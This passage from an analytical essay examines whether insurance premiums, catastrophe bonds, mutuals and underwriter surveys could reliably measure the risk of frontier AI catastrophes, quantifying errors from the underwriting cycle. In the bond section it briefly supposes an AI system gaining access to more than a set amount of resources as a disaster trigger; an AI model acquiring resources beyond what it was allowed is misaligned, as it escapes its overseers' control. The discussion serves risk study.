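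| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act, for companies that develop or deploy their own models | – |
| PICC, in China | Infringement of intellectual property, image rights and reputation by generative AI | – |

Insurers advertise some of these limits but generally negotiate premiums in private, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate on line, let alone a multiple. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI. This is evidence of how much buyers value the cover, not of the expected loss.

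Most of these products are for companies that use AI, and they cover fairly ordinary failures. Even if their premiums were public, we could infer little from them about the risk of a catastrophe at a frontier developer.

The market may grow quickly. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should develop as one did for cyber risks. But Allen points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to become mainstream.

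### What frontier developers can buy

According to an October 2025 Financial Times report that Allen cites, OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. Kalinich said then that the industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models. By contrast, a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover in mature lines such as property insurance.

In the public prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that individual insurers, and even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Sellers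 reports that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5bn copyright settlement.

The warning about capacity concerns the size of a possible loss, not its probability. Trout puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at roughly $16tn, about 22 times reinsurers' capital at the end of 2024. An AI disaster that expensive would exceed the industry's capacity whether its yearly chance was 1% or one in a million.

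Companies also write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). No insurance premium could measure the risk of extinction, because nobody would survive to make a claim.

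Developers may not want much of the cover that insurers do offer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $131bn on hand. A $300m policy, the size of OpenAI's, would add only 0.2% to that. Anthropic therefore has little reason to pay several times the expected loss for such a policy, although it has also committed to spending roughly $800bn on computing. A developer can lack insurance because it doesn't want to buy it, as well as because insurers refuse to sell it.

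A liability premium also leaves out harm that the developer does not have to pay for. Under OpenAI's standard business terms, its liability to a customer cannot exceed what that customer paid in the previous 12 months. According to Allen, Anthropic and other model providers offer comparable terms, with exceptions for intellectual property claims. If a customer pays $1m a year and a faulty model costs it $50m, the customer or its insurers bear the other $49m. A developer could reduce its expected claims by tightening its contracts, without making its models safer.

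### The argument that insurers can price AI catastrophes

Trout argues that insurers price catastrophic risk quite well when they cover it knowingly, even with very little data. The main example is nuclear power in the 1970s, when insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor years (a reactor year is one reactor operating for one year). The latest government report at the time put the figure at one in 20,000. According to Trout, only the insurers' estimate turned out to be within the right order of magnitude.

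Whether the insurers' or the government's estimate looks more accurate depends on the period and on what counts as a serious accident. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, American reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor years. An accident that early was quite likely if the insurers were right, but had only about a 2% chance if the government was. However, the United States has had no other accident as severe in roughly 5,000 reactor years. Over that longer record, the insurers' figure was about 12 times too high and the government's about four times too low. Trout would attribute some of the difference to safety improvements that insurers encouraged, and the insurers' figure may also have covered less severe incidents.

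The example supports the claim that insurers can form useful estimates of a new risk, but it does not show that outsiders could have recovered those estimates from nuclear premiums. Those premiums also had to pay for capital, and they did not cover the worst accidents, because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited private insurers' losses by creating a federal backstop above the private layer.

Trout thinks AI should be easier to study than early nuclear power, because insurers can cheaply test a live AI system by trying to make it misbehave. However, Allen cites a June 2026 analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, which found that restricted access to models such as Claude Mythos and worn-out public benchmarks prevent insurers from evaluating frontier models, leaving them to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

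Trout was responding to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risks in a way that encourages developers to reduce them. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, where insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for little security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. These insurers also reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reporting of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data.

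Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently started scanning customers' systems continuously and requiring controls such as multi-factor authentication. Cyber insurance is also profitable, which suggests that insurers get the average price about right. Trout argues that an accurate average would still be useful, because it would make AI developers as a group pay for the risks they create.

Anyone using premiums to measure risk needs them to be accurate for each developer, not only on average. Comparing the premiums that several developers are charged at the same time avoids most of the effect of the underwriting cycle, but it only works if insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one, which Schwarcz and Wolff doubt. If they are right, the comparison may provide little information about safety.

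Insurers that cannot observe safety directly may base premiums on a company's size. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If its insurer charged a fixed share of revenue, the premium would have risen 45% too. Some of that increase would reflect added risk, since wider use creates more opportunities for harm, but it would not mean that Anthropic's models had become more dangerous.

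Trout concedes another of the sceptics' points, that a liability insurer can gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Such tactics can lower liability premiums while making further harm more likely.

### AI catastrophe bonds

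*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds that would pay out after a defined AI disaster. The spread would combine a base rate with a surcharge tied to an independent index of the developer's safety practices. Investors could compare developers and charge the riskier ones more.

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of principal a year, and that investors would want another four to six times that amount for bearing the risk:

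2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

Their "risk multiple" of 4 to 6 includes only the part of the spread above expected loss. Dividing the whole spread by the expected loss gives 5 to 7. They base their range on Artemis data, which they summarise as multiples of roughly 2 to 5, with higher ones for new or poorly modelled risks. But Artemis's multiples already include the expected loss. If the 4 to 6 range included it too, the spread would be only 8% to 12%.

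Reti and Weil then suppose that five large developers each pay $10m a year. The total of $50m would buy about $357m of cover at a spread of 14%, or $500m at 10%. These amounts are close to the $415m of cyber catastrophe bonds that sponsors issued in 2023. But the same AI bond could have cost about twice as much in 2024 as they expect. AM Best reported multiples of 10 to 11 for cyber bonds that year. At those multiples, cover with an expected loss of 2% would cost 20% to 22% a year, and $50m would buy only $227m to $250m of it. By April 2026 cyber multiples had fallen to between 5 and 8.5, which fits Reti and Weil's assumption better.

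The 2% is a guess, because there is no established model for AI disasters as there is for hurricanes. Reti and Weil hope that safety evaluations by organisations such as METR could supply some of the missing information. If so, the surcharge would reflect the evaluators' assessment and only the rest of the spread would reflect investors' own views, so an observer should separate the two.

The trigger also affects what the price measures. If a bond pays only after a court awards damages, investors would charge for the chance that a disaster happens and a court holds the developer liable in time. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 2% and investors expected half of the resulting lawsuits to succeed, the bond's yearly chance of loss would be 1%. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry would avoid disputes about blame, but the bond's price would be a poor measure of any one company's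 risk. Reti and Weil also consider triggers based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. Bonds with these triggers would pay quickly, but choosing an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe is hard.

A related proposal, the AI risk bond, would let each developer define its own trigger. Independent auditors would assess the developer's risk management, and investors would demand a higher yield if they thought the system dangerous, its behaviour unpredictable or the trigger badly written. The yield would therefore reflect investors' views about a risk that nobody can calculate objectively. But a developer could also lower its yield by choosing a less likely trigger, so the yields on different developers' bonds would not be directly comparable.

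A simple model shows why the yield depends on more than perceived risk. Suppose an investor can put a dollar into a safe asset that returns r, or into a bond that returns R unless a disaster wipes it out. The investor thinks the chance of a disaster is p, and a measures the investor's dislike of risk. With a standard utility function, the two investments are equally attractive when

(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

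With a safe return of 4% (r = 1.04), a 2% chance of disaster and a = 1, the bond must pay 3.8 percentage points more than the safe asset. This extra yield rises to 7.9 points if the perceived chance of disaster doubles to 4%, and to 7.7 points if a doubles to 2 instead. An observer who saw only the yield could hardly tell the two changes apart.

### What an unsold bond would mean

Reti and Weil argue that if AI catastrophe bonds did not sell at plausible prices, that too would be evidence that the risk may be higher than developers or regulators have assumed. Investors who expected frequent disasters would refuse a 10% spread, but investors could also refuse it for reasons unrelated to the chance of a disaster.

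One reason is a shortage of capital. In early 2023, new catastrophe bonds paid an average spread of about 11.5%. An AI bond that paid 10% to 14% and had no established risk model might have struggled to attract investors then, even if everyone agreed that its expected loss was 2%.

Unfamiliarity is another. Investors have to study a new kind of bond, and a fund may not think this worthwhile for an issue of a few hundred million dollars. Investors may also suspect that the developer knows more about its models than they do and is selling the bond because the risk is worse than it looks.

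Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to fall. Investors like hurricane bonds because storms have little to do with the stock market, and an AI bond would lack this advantage. Suppose an AI disaster would reduce the value of investors' other holdings so much that an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to them as in normal times. Before any further charge for capital or novelty, they would need a spread of about 6% to compensate for a 2% yearly chance of losing everything, compared with about 2% for a hurricane bond with the same chance of loss.

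Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, which could reduce the spread they require. But the bet would lose money while those shares rose, and the shares might fall less than expected in a disaster. The natural buyers might be funds that already bet against AI companies, since their other investments would make money in a disaster. But such funds probably have much less to invest than the pension funds behind many catastrophe bonds.

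In the simple model above, an investor will refuse the bond at any yield if the perceived chance of disaster is too high. With a = 1, the cut-off is about 35%. With a = 4, it is 1.6%, so the investor would reject a bond with a 2% chance of loss whatever it paid. The model exaggerates such refusals because the investor in it must put all their money into one asset. Still, a failed sale could come from a high estimate of the risk or a strong dislike of it.

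A failed bond sale is weaker evidence of high risk if bonds would often fail to sell even when the risk is low. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is much higher than developers claim. If the bond would fail to sell 90% of the time when the risk is high and 60% of the time when it is low, a failed sale should raise that 20% to only about 27%. In an established market, where a low-risk bond would fail to sell just 10% of the time, a failed sale should raise it to 69%. Reti and Weil are probably right that a failed sale signals higher risk, but the signal would be weakest for the first AI bonds.

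Allen recounts that, before the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at any price utilities could pay. The later accident record suggests that they were reacting more to the size of the worst possible loss and their own inexperience than to a high chance of such a loss. A failed bond sale would be more informative if two AI developers offered bonds with identical terms in the same week and investors bought only one.

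If an AI bond sold easily in a market with as much capital as there was in mid-2026, the reason could be that investors thought the risk was low or that they had more money than they could place elsewhere. A lack of new bonds would not prove that investors had refused them, because cheap reinsurance can make bonds unnecessary, as it did for cyber risk in 2026.

### Where the capital would come from

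Some of the new AI insurers sell policies but rely on other companies' capital. Armilla, for example, is an agent backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital, which operate at Lloyd's of London. When insurers use the same capital for AI and other risks, a costly hurricane season can make AI cover more expensive. Cheap capital in 2025 and 2026 may also have helped these start-ups enter the market. The AI premiums charged by general insurers and reinsurers are therefore likely to rise and fall with the underwriting cycle.

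Catastrophe bonds would pass on market swings more directly. The specialist funds that bought AI bonds would compare their spreads with those on hurricane bonds, so the two spreads would tend to move together. The stock market would also affect AI bond spreads. After a sharp fall in AI shares, investors might demand higher spreads because they had less money or had become more cautious, even though nothing about the models had changed.

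A developer could avoid most of these swings by using a captive, an insurance company that the developer owns and that insures only the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this option. Allen describes a captive as a partition within the company's own balance sheet. Its premium would be a payment from one part of the business to another, perhaps set with taxes in mind, so it would be a poor measure of risk. The price the captive paid an outside reinsurer would be more informative, but it would also follow the reinsurance market.

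Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the developers would own together. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), proposes that the mutual enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. Nuclear operators already insure some of their risks through a mutual. Members would understand frontier models better than most outside insurers, so a mutual might tell careful developers from careless ones more accurately than the cyber insurers that Schwarcz and Wolff criticise.

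A mutual funded by its members would have its own cycle, though it would not have to raise premiums after a hurricane. If five developers contributed $1bn each and the mutual paid a $2bn claim, rebuilding its capital over five years would require an extra $80m a year from each member, even if the accident had taught nobody anything new about the risk.

The mutual's members might also run short of money at the same time. Trout compares the danger to Three Mile Island, after which public opposition and stricter regulation hurt the whole nuclear industry. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI as a risk to Anthropic's own business. After such an incident, investors might refuse to lend to any of the five developers just when the mutual needed more capital. If the mutual bought reinsurance to guard against this, its premiums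 would again depend partly on the wider market.

A government could supply capital for the largest losses, as Allen proposes, which would protect premiums from some of these swings. But premiums would then no longer reflect the most extreme outcomes, so a low premium could be due to either low risk or the government backstop, as with terrorism cover after 2002.

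## How large the error in a premium-based estimate of AI risk would be

There is no long record of premiums for AI catastrophes, so nobody can yet measure how far those premiums differ from the risk. Catastrophe bonds show how much the price of an unchanged risk can vary, and applying the same variation to AI gives a rough idea of the error. The result is only an illustration, because investors may treat AI quite differently from hurricanes.

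### Estimating a risk from its price

The spread on a catastrophe bond equals its expected loss times its multiple, so in logarithms the two parts add up:

log(spread) = log(expected loss) + log(multiple).

An observer who knows only the spread has to assume a multiple to work out the expected loss:

estimated expected loss = spread ÷ assumed multiple = actual expected loss × (actual multiple ÷ assumed multiple).

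The "actual" expected loss here is the figure that insurers or investors believe, which may itself be wrong. Reti and Weil's article in AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% for an AI bond and gives a range of roughly 2 to 5 for past multiples. If an observer always assumes a multiple of 3.5, the estimates come out like this:

| Actual multiple | Spread on a 2% expected loss | Estimated expected loss | Error |
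|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1.1% | −43% |
| 3.5 | 7% | 2.0% | none |
| 5 | 10% | 2.9% | +43% |

A single estimate is wrong by at most 43% in this example. A comparison between two dates can be further off, because the multiple may be at its lowest on the first date and its highest on the second. The estimated risk would then rise 2.5-fold even though the actual risk had not changed.

A swing of that size could hide a doubling of the risk. If the expected loss rises from 2% to 4% while the multiple falls from 5 to 2, the spread drops from 10% to 8%, and the observer concludes that the risk has fallen by a fifth. A tenfold rise in expected loss, from 2% to 20%, would still be obvious because the spread would rise from 10% to 40%.

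The range of 2 to 5 roughly fits yearly averages, which rose from 1.9 in 2017 to 4.5 in 2023. Quarterly averages vary more. Artemis reports a fall from 6.87 to 3.68 between the third and fourth quarters of 2023, though much of that came from a change in the mix of bonds. Most yearly changes are smaller. A 16% price fall, like reinsurance's in 2026, would make a 2% expected loss look like 1.7%. It would take about five such years in a row to produce a 2.5-fold error.

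The error should also be smaller for frequent, moderate losses, which probably include those caused by faulty customer-service chatbots. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims, which means charging 1.7 to 2.5 times expected claims. Mistaking one end of that range for the other would change the estimate by a factor of only 1.5.

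For very rare losses, the error can be much larger than 2.5-fold, because the multiple depends on the expected loss. In the fully funded $100m contract described earlier, investors want a return on nearly the whole $100m however unlikely the disaster is. With a 0.2% chance of loss and a required return of 8%, the premium is about $8.4m, made up of $0.2m for the expected loss, $0.2m for expenses as before, and $8.0m for the return on the remaining $99.8m. If the chance of loss rises tenfold to 2% and the required return halves to 4%, the premium falls to $6.1m. This is an extreme case, since real investors accept a smaller capital load on safer bonds, but it shows that a tenfold rise in a remote risk could go unnoticed.

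After talking to insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6% to 10% of the limit for up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover. If premiums are 2 to 5 times the expected loss, those prices imply an expected loss of 1.2% to 5% of the limit a year. With the multiple of 10 that some cyber catastrophe bonds had in 2024, the lower end drops to 0.6%. The highest estimate is therefore about eight times the lowest, even before market changes move premiums.

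### Averaging over several years

Hard and soft markets last for years, so premiums in neighbouring years share much of the same error. Averaging ten years of premiums would therefore reduce the typical error by less than the roughly two thirds expected if the errors were independent.

Suppose that 80% of any deviation from the normal multiple remains a year later, which is a yearly autocorrelation (ρ) of 0.8. A series of n yearly prices is then worth roughly this many independent ones:

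n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ) = 10 × 0.2 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1.1.

This formula is an approximation for long series. The exact calculation for ten years gives about 1.8 independent observations, which reduces the typical error by only a quarter. Halving the error would take about 31 years of prices.

The figure of 0.8 is an assumption. Averaging would work better if prices followed a real cycle, because high years would then offset low ones. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (2019) describes how researchers have looked for such a cycle by fitting the two-lag model. With the coefficients that Boyer and colleagues estimated for US insurers' profits between 1967 and 2004, ten years of prices would be equivalent to between four and five independent observations. But the evidence for that cycle is weak, and it concerns the profits of a whole industry rather than the price of rare risks.

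A long average also mixes the risk from today's AI systems with the risk from much older ones. If the risk doubled every two years, its average over the past ten years would be a third of its current level. Averaging would then introduce a larger error than the 2.5-fold swing it was supposed to remove.

### Comparing developers on the same date

When insurers quote prices for two developers on the same day, both quotes reflect the same market conditions. If both premiums are also the same multiple of expected losses, the ratio of the premiums equals the ratio of the expected losses.

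Equal multiples are unlikely if one developer is much riskier than the other. Suppose developer A has an expected loss of 1% and developer B has one of 2%, and investors add the same capital load to both:

| Capital load | A's spread | B's spread | How much riskier B appears from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (soft market) | 3% | 4% | 33% |
| 4 points | 5% | 6% | 20% |
| 8 points (hard market) | 9% | 10% | 11% |

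B is always twice as risky as A, but the ratio of their spreads greatly understates this, especially in a hard market. The difference between their spreads works better here because it is always one percentage point. But if investors know A well and charge it a load of 3.5 points, while charging B a load of 4.5, the difference doubles to two points. The observer would attribute the extra point to B's safety record, when it came from investors' unfamiliarity with B.

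If Schwarcz and Wolff are right that insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, premiums would mostly reflect each developer's size and the sectors that use its products.

There are also very few developers to compare. Trout would prefer to require a handful of frontier developers to buy at least $2bn of catastrophe cover each, probably from a single mutual or a compulsory pool of insurers. Trout expects prices to swing less in such a concentrated market, as they have in nuclear insurance, so the cyclical error would shrink. But one institution would then set all the premiums, so a mistake in its method would affect every developer's estimate.

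Even an accurate comparison between developers would not reveal a rise in risk that they all share. If every developer's expected loss doubled, their relative positions would stay the same. Frontier developers use similar methods and often release models of similar ability within months of one another, so much of any change in risk is probably common to all of them.

### Correcting with the price of other risks

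An observer tracking AI risk over time could use hurricane bonds to measure changes in the price of capital. If the multiple on hurricane bonds falls by a third, the observer would assume that the multiple on AI bonds has also fallen by a third and attribute only the rest of the change in the AI spread to a change in risk.

Cyber bonds suggest that dividing by the average multiple on all catastrophe bonds could correct the estimate fairly well. Cyber bond multiples fell by about 36% between 2024 and April 2026, and an observer who assumed a constant multiple would have mistaken this for a fall in cyber risk. The correction reduces the apparent fall to 9%. This is only one case, and AM Best's figures for cyber multiples are rough.

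It works less well when the benchmark covers losses that are much more or less frequent. Suppose the capital load on all bonds falls from 6 points to 3 and no risk changes. The benchmark bond has an expected loss of 2.5%, so its multiple falls from 3.4 to 2.2. The same correction gives the wrong answer for rarer and more frequent losses:

| Expected loss | Multiple before | Multiple after | Apparent change in risk after the correction |
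|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13 | 7 | −17% |
| 2.5% (benchmark) | 3.4 | 2.2 | none |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.3 | +26% |

Subtracting the benchmark's capital load would work in this example only because every bond has the same load. In practice, the observer would need a benchmark with nearly the same expected loss as the AI bond, and would have to know the AI bond's expected loss to choose one.

Hurricane bonds also can't be used to detect a shortage of capital that affects only AI. Trout thinks private insurers probably wouldn't offer enough cover much beyond $500m. Suppose developers want more cover as they grow, and the multiple rises from 5 to 8 as insurers approach their limit. If hurricane multiples stay the same, the correction removes none of this increase, and the observer concludes that AI risk has risen by 60%. A fall in AI shares could have a similar effect by making investors less willing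 to hold AI bonds.

There may also be too few AI bonds for the comparison. Hurricane bonds trade regularly, but months could pass between sales of AI bonds, as happened with cyber bonds in 2026. Catastrophe bond spreads fell 9.5% in September 2026, so comparing an AI price from the end of August with a benchmark from the end of September would produce an error of about 10%. With only one or two sales a year, the observer couldn't tell whether a high price reflected the risk, a badly written trigger or a single cautious fund.

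### Including limits and exclusions

Premiums are only one part of an insurer's response to a risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists eight classic criteria of insurability associated with a 1982 work by Berliner. They include the premium, the largest possible loss, the limits on cover and what the customer knows that the insurer does not.

If we ignore changes in a policy's terms, cover can seem to have become cheaper when it has become more expensive. Suppose a developer pays 10% of the limit for cover with an expected loss of 2% of the limit. The next year it pays 8%, but the insurer now excludes attacks on critical infrastructure, which made up 40% of the expected loss. The premium has fallen by a fifth, but the expected loss on the remaining cover is only 1.2%, so the ratio of premium to expected loss has risen from 5 to 6.7.

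To make this correction, the observer needs to know that the excluded attacks made up 40% of the expected loss. If each threat's share of the expected loss were known, the observer would hardly need the premium. For an unfamiliar risk, the observer can usually say only that cover became narrower and that the premium understates the increase in the cost of cover.

Limits don't show why a price changed either, because insurers may offer less cover at a higher price both when they become more worried about AI and when they lose capital.

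Exclusions can be more informative when they are specific. If insurers exclude AI-assisted biological attacks for every developer while loosening their other terms, a general shortage of capital is an unlikely explanation. But insurers could still be responding to the size of the possible loss rather than its probability.

### Asking for the expected loss separately

Insurers could also report the probability and size of the losses they expect. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate these for AI disasters that have never happened. One group writes detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how likely each is and how much it would cost.

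The idea comes partly from the US terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb in Atlanta with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. Because the programme asks for losses rather than premiums, the price of capital doesn't affect the answers. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask insurers how probable each scenario is.

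Suppose underwriters put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid at 0.5% and its cost at $20bn, and the chance of a chemical attack at 0.1% and its cost at $50bn. The expected yearly losses are $100m and $50m, or $150m in total. Carpenter and colleagues compare this total with the estimate of an analyst who relies on past events and notices only some of the possible disasters. If the analyst's estimate covers a quarter of the expected loss, it is too low by 75%, or $112.5m a year. Adding new scenarios can reduce this gap over time, but there will always be disasters that nobody has imagined.

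Most of these disasters will never happen, so nobody can check the underwriters' estimates against outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues allow for this by adding random errors that average zero. But real underwriters may all make the same mistake, particularly if they rely on the same risk models, a problem that *A simulation of the insurance industry* investigates. If ten underwriters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by only about a quarter.

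Close agreement between estimates is weak evidence of accuracy when they may share a source. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among AI researchers. Kauk thinks the models probably repeated what people had already written, including published surveys.

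Underwriters' fears could also rise and fall with recent events. Carpenter and colleagues separate the people who write the scenarios from the people who estimate their probabilities, so that underwriters can give a frightening but implausible scenario a low probability. They acknowledge that anxious underwriters could still exaggerate the risk. Holzheu and Finucane found that insurers' ordinary loss estimates also vary with the underwriting cycle. Asking underwriters for expected losses would therefore remove the capital load but might not remove the whole effect of the cycle.

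Underwriters don't lose money when their answer to a survey turns out to be wrong, whereas an insurer that charges too little does. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes paying for honest answers to restore some of this incentive to be accurate. Developers of models above a certain size would have to buy protection from the government for disasters that private insurers cannot cover. They would pay a fee for each training run, based on the government's estimate of how much harm various disasters would cause and experts' estimates of how likely those disasters are. The government would not need private investors to supply the capital, so the fee would not have to follow the underwriting cycle.

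The payments would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Experts give an answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn a bonus if their answer proves more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put a risk between 1% and 2%, but the average prediction across all the experts was that only 20% would, the experts who chose that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly, provided that enough others do too.

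Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, because a lower estimate would reduce their fee. Trout suggests excluding a developer's own answer when calculating its fee and ensuring that most respondents are independent experts. The government would also have to prevent collusion, and Trout says the method needs more testing.

Trout would bar participants from surveying other experts just before the official survey, because those who did so could predict the answers without using their own knowledge. Public surveys might cause the same problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of what experts and experienced forecasters believe about AI, so participants might already have a good idea of what others will say. Even if everyone answered honestly, the fee would reflect what experts believe, and they could all be wrong.

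### Noise and bias after a disaster

Some errors in a premium-based estimate would be noise, as likely to make it too high as too low. For example, a hurricane could raise the price of AI cover and a stock market boom could lower it, but neither event depends on how dangerous AI is. Such errors would average out over enough years of data.

An AI disaster would cause a bias instead. It would give insurers a reason to raise their estimate of the risk and would also destroy some of the capital they need to cover it. Here is what an observer who always assumes a multiple of 3.5 might conclude:

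| | Insurers' expected loss | Multiple | Spread | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | 2% | 2.5 | 5% | 1.4% |
| Just after it | 3% | 5 | 15% | 4.3% |
| After several quiet years | 2.5% | 2 | 5% | 1.4% |

Suppose that after a disaster, insurers raise their estimate of the risk by half, but an observer who infers the risk from premiums thinks it has tripled. A few years later, insurers still think the risk is 25% higher than before the disaster, while the observer thinks it has returned to its old level. Premium-based estimates would therefore exaggerate the risk after losses and understate it after quiet periods. Data from more disasters and quiet periods would not remove this error, because it has the same direction at the same stage of each cycle.

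Most observations would probably come from quiet periods, when insurers' capital grows and prices fall. These periods make up 59% of an average cycle in the calibrated model in *Robust Investment-Driven Insurance Pricing and Liquidity Management* (2026). Someone who treated each price change as evidence that the risk had changed would therefore conclude most of the time that AI was becoming safer. Insurers entering a new market could add to this error because, as Trout points out, they may charge low premiums to gain market share and collect claims data. AI would then look safest in the years before its first large loss.

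Because the direction of the bias is known, an observer should attribute only part of the increase in premiums after an AI disaster to greater risk, but it is hard to know how much. Reinsurance prices almost doubled after the hurricanes of 2005, and changed beliefs about risk could explain anything from less than a fifth of that increase to all of it, depending on the model.

The corrections also work least well after a disaster. Comparing developers' premiums would not help if the disaster made insurers more worried about all of them. Hurricane insurance prices would show whether capital had become scarce across the market, but not whether the few investors willing to cover AI had lost their money. Underwriters could report their expected losses separately, but fear after the disaster might have raised those estimates too.

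### How the error compares with expert disagreement

Expert estimates of the risk that AI causes extinction or a similar outcome vary widely. The 1,321 AI researchers whose answers Kauk analysed gave a median probability of 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Those figures differ by a factor of about 170, so a 2.5-fold error is small by comparison.

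The gaps between groups are much narrower for less extreme events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey on the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100bn in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among experienced forecasters with good records and 35% among the public. At a constant yearly rate, these are about 4%, 5% and 2% a year. The difference between the experts and the forecasters is far smaller than the error a full market swing could cause, although the medians don't show disagreement within each group.

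The swing in premiums is also larger than the effect experts expect from ordinary safety measures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in losses between 2025 and 2030. Experts who assessed AI systems with dangerous capabilities gave an average probability of 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as usual, and about 12% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. By these estimates, the precautions would reduce the risk by a little under half. If insurers lowered their expected losses by that much, a move from a soft market to a hard one could still leave premiums higher than before.

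Faster AI progress might be easier to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Their median estimate for 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For 2030, the estimates were 0.08% and 1%, more than a tenfold difference. If insurers' expected losses changed by as much, the change might be visible in premiums despite the cycle, at least for risks that are not too remote.

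The cycle matters less for estimating the level of a risk than for tracking changes in it. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the yearly chance of an insured AI disaster lies between 0.2% and 20%, a hundredfold range. Suppose also that insurers' estimates are uncertain over a tenfold range and the multiple over a 2.5-fold range, with independent, lognormal errors. Seeing a premium would narrow the observer's range to about ninefold. Also knowing the multiple exactly would narrow it only to about eightfold, because most of the remaining doubt concerns the insurers' estimate.

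When an observer compares premiums from year to year to see whether frontier AI is becoming more dangerous, some of the insurers' errors cancel out. An insurer that always estimates half the true risk will still report a doubling correctly. But the multiple of expected losses that insurers charge changes with the underwriting cycle, so it doesn't cancel out, and the cycle can become the main source of error.

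Premiums would also provide little information about the outcomes on which experts disagree most. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers could probably withstand catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but much larger ones would be almost uninsurable. A $500m policy pays $500m whether the disaster costs $1bn or $1tn, so its price depends on how often insurers expect a disaster large enough to trigger it. Two insurers could agree on that price even if one put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the other put it at 0.12%.
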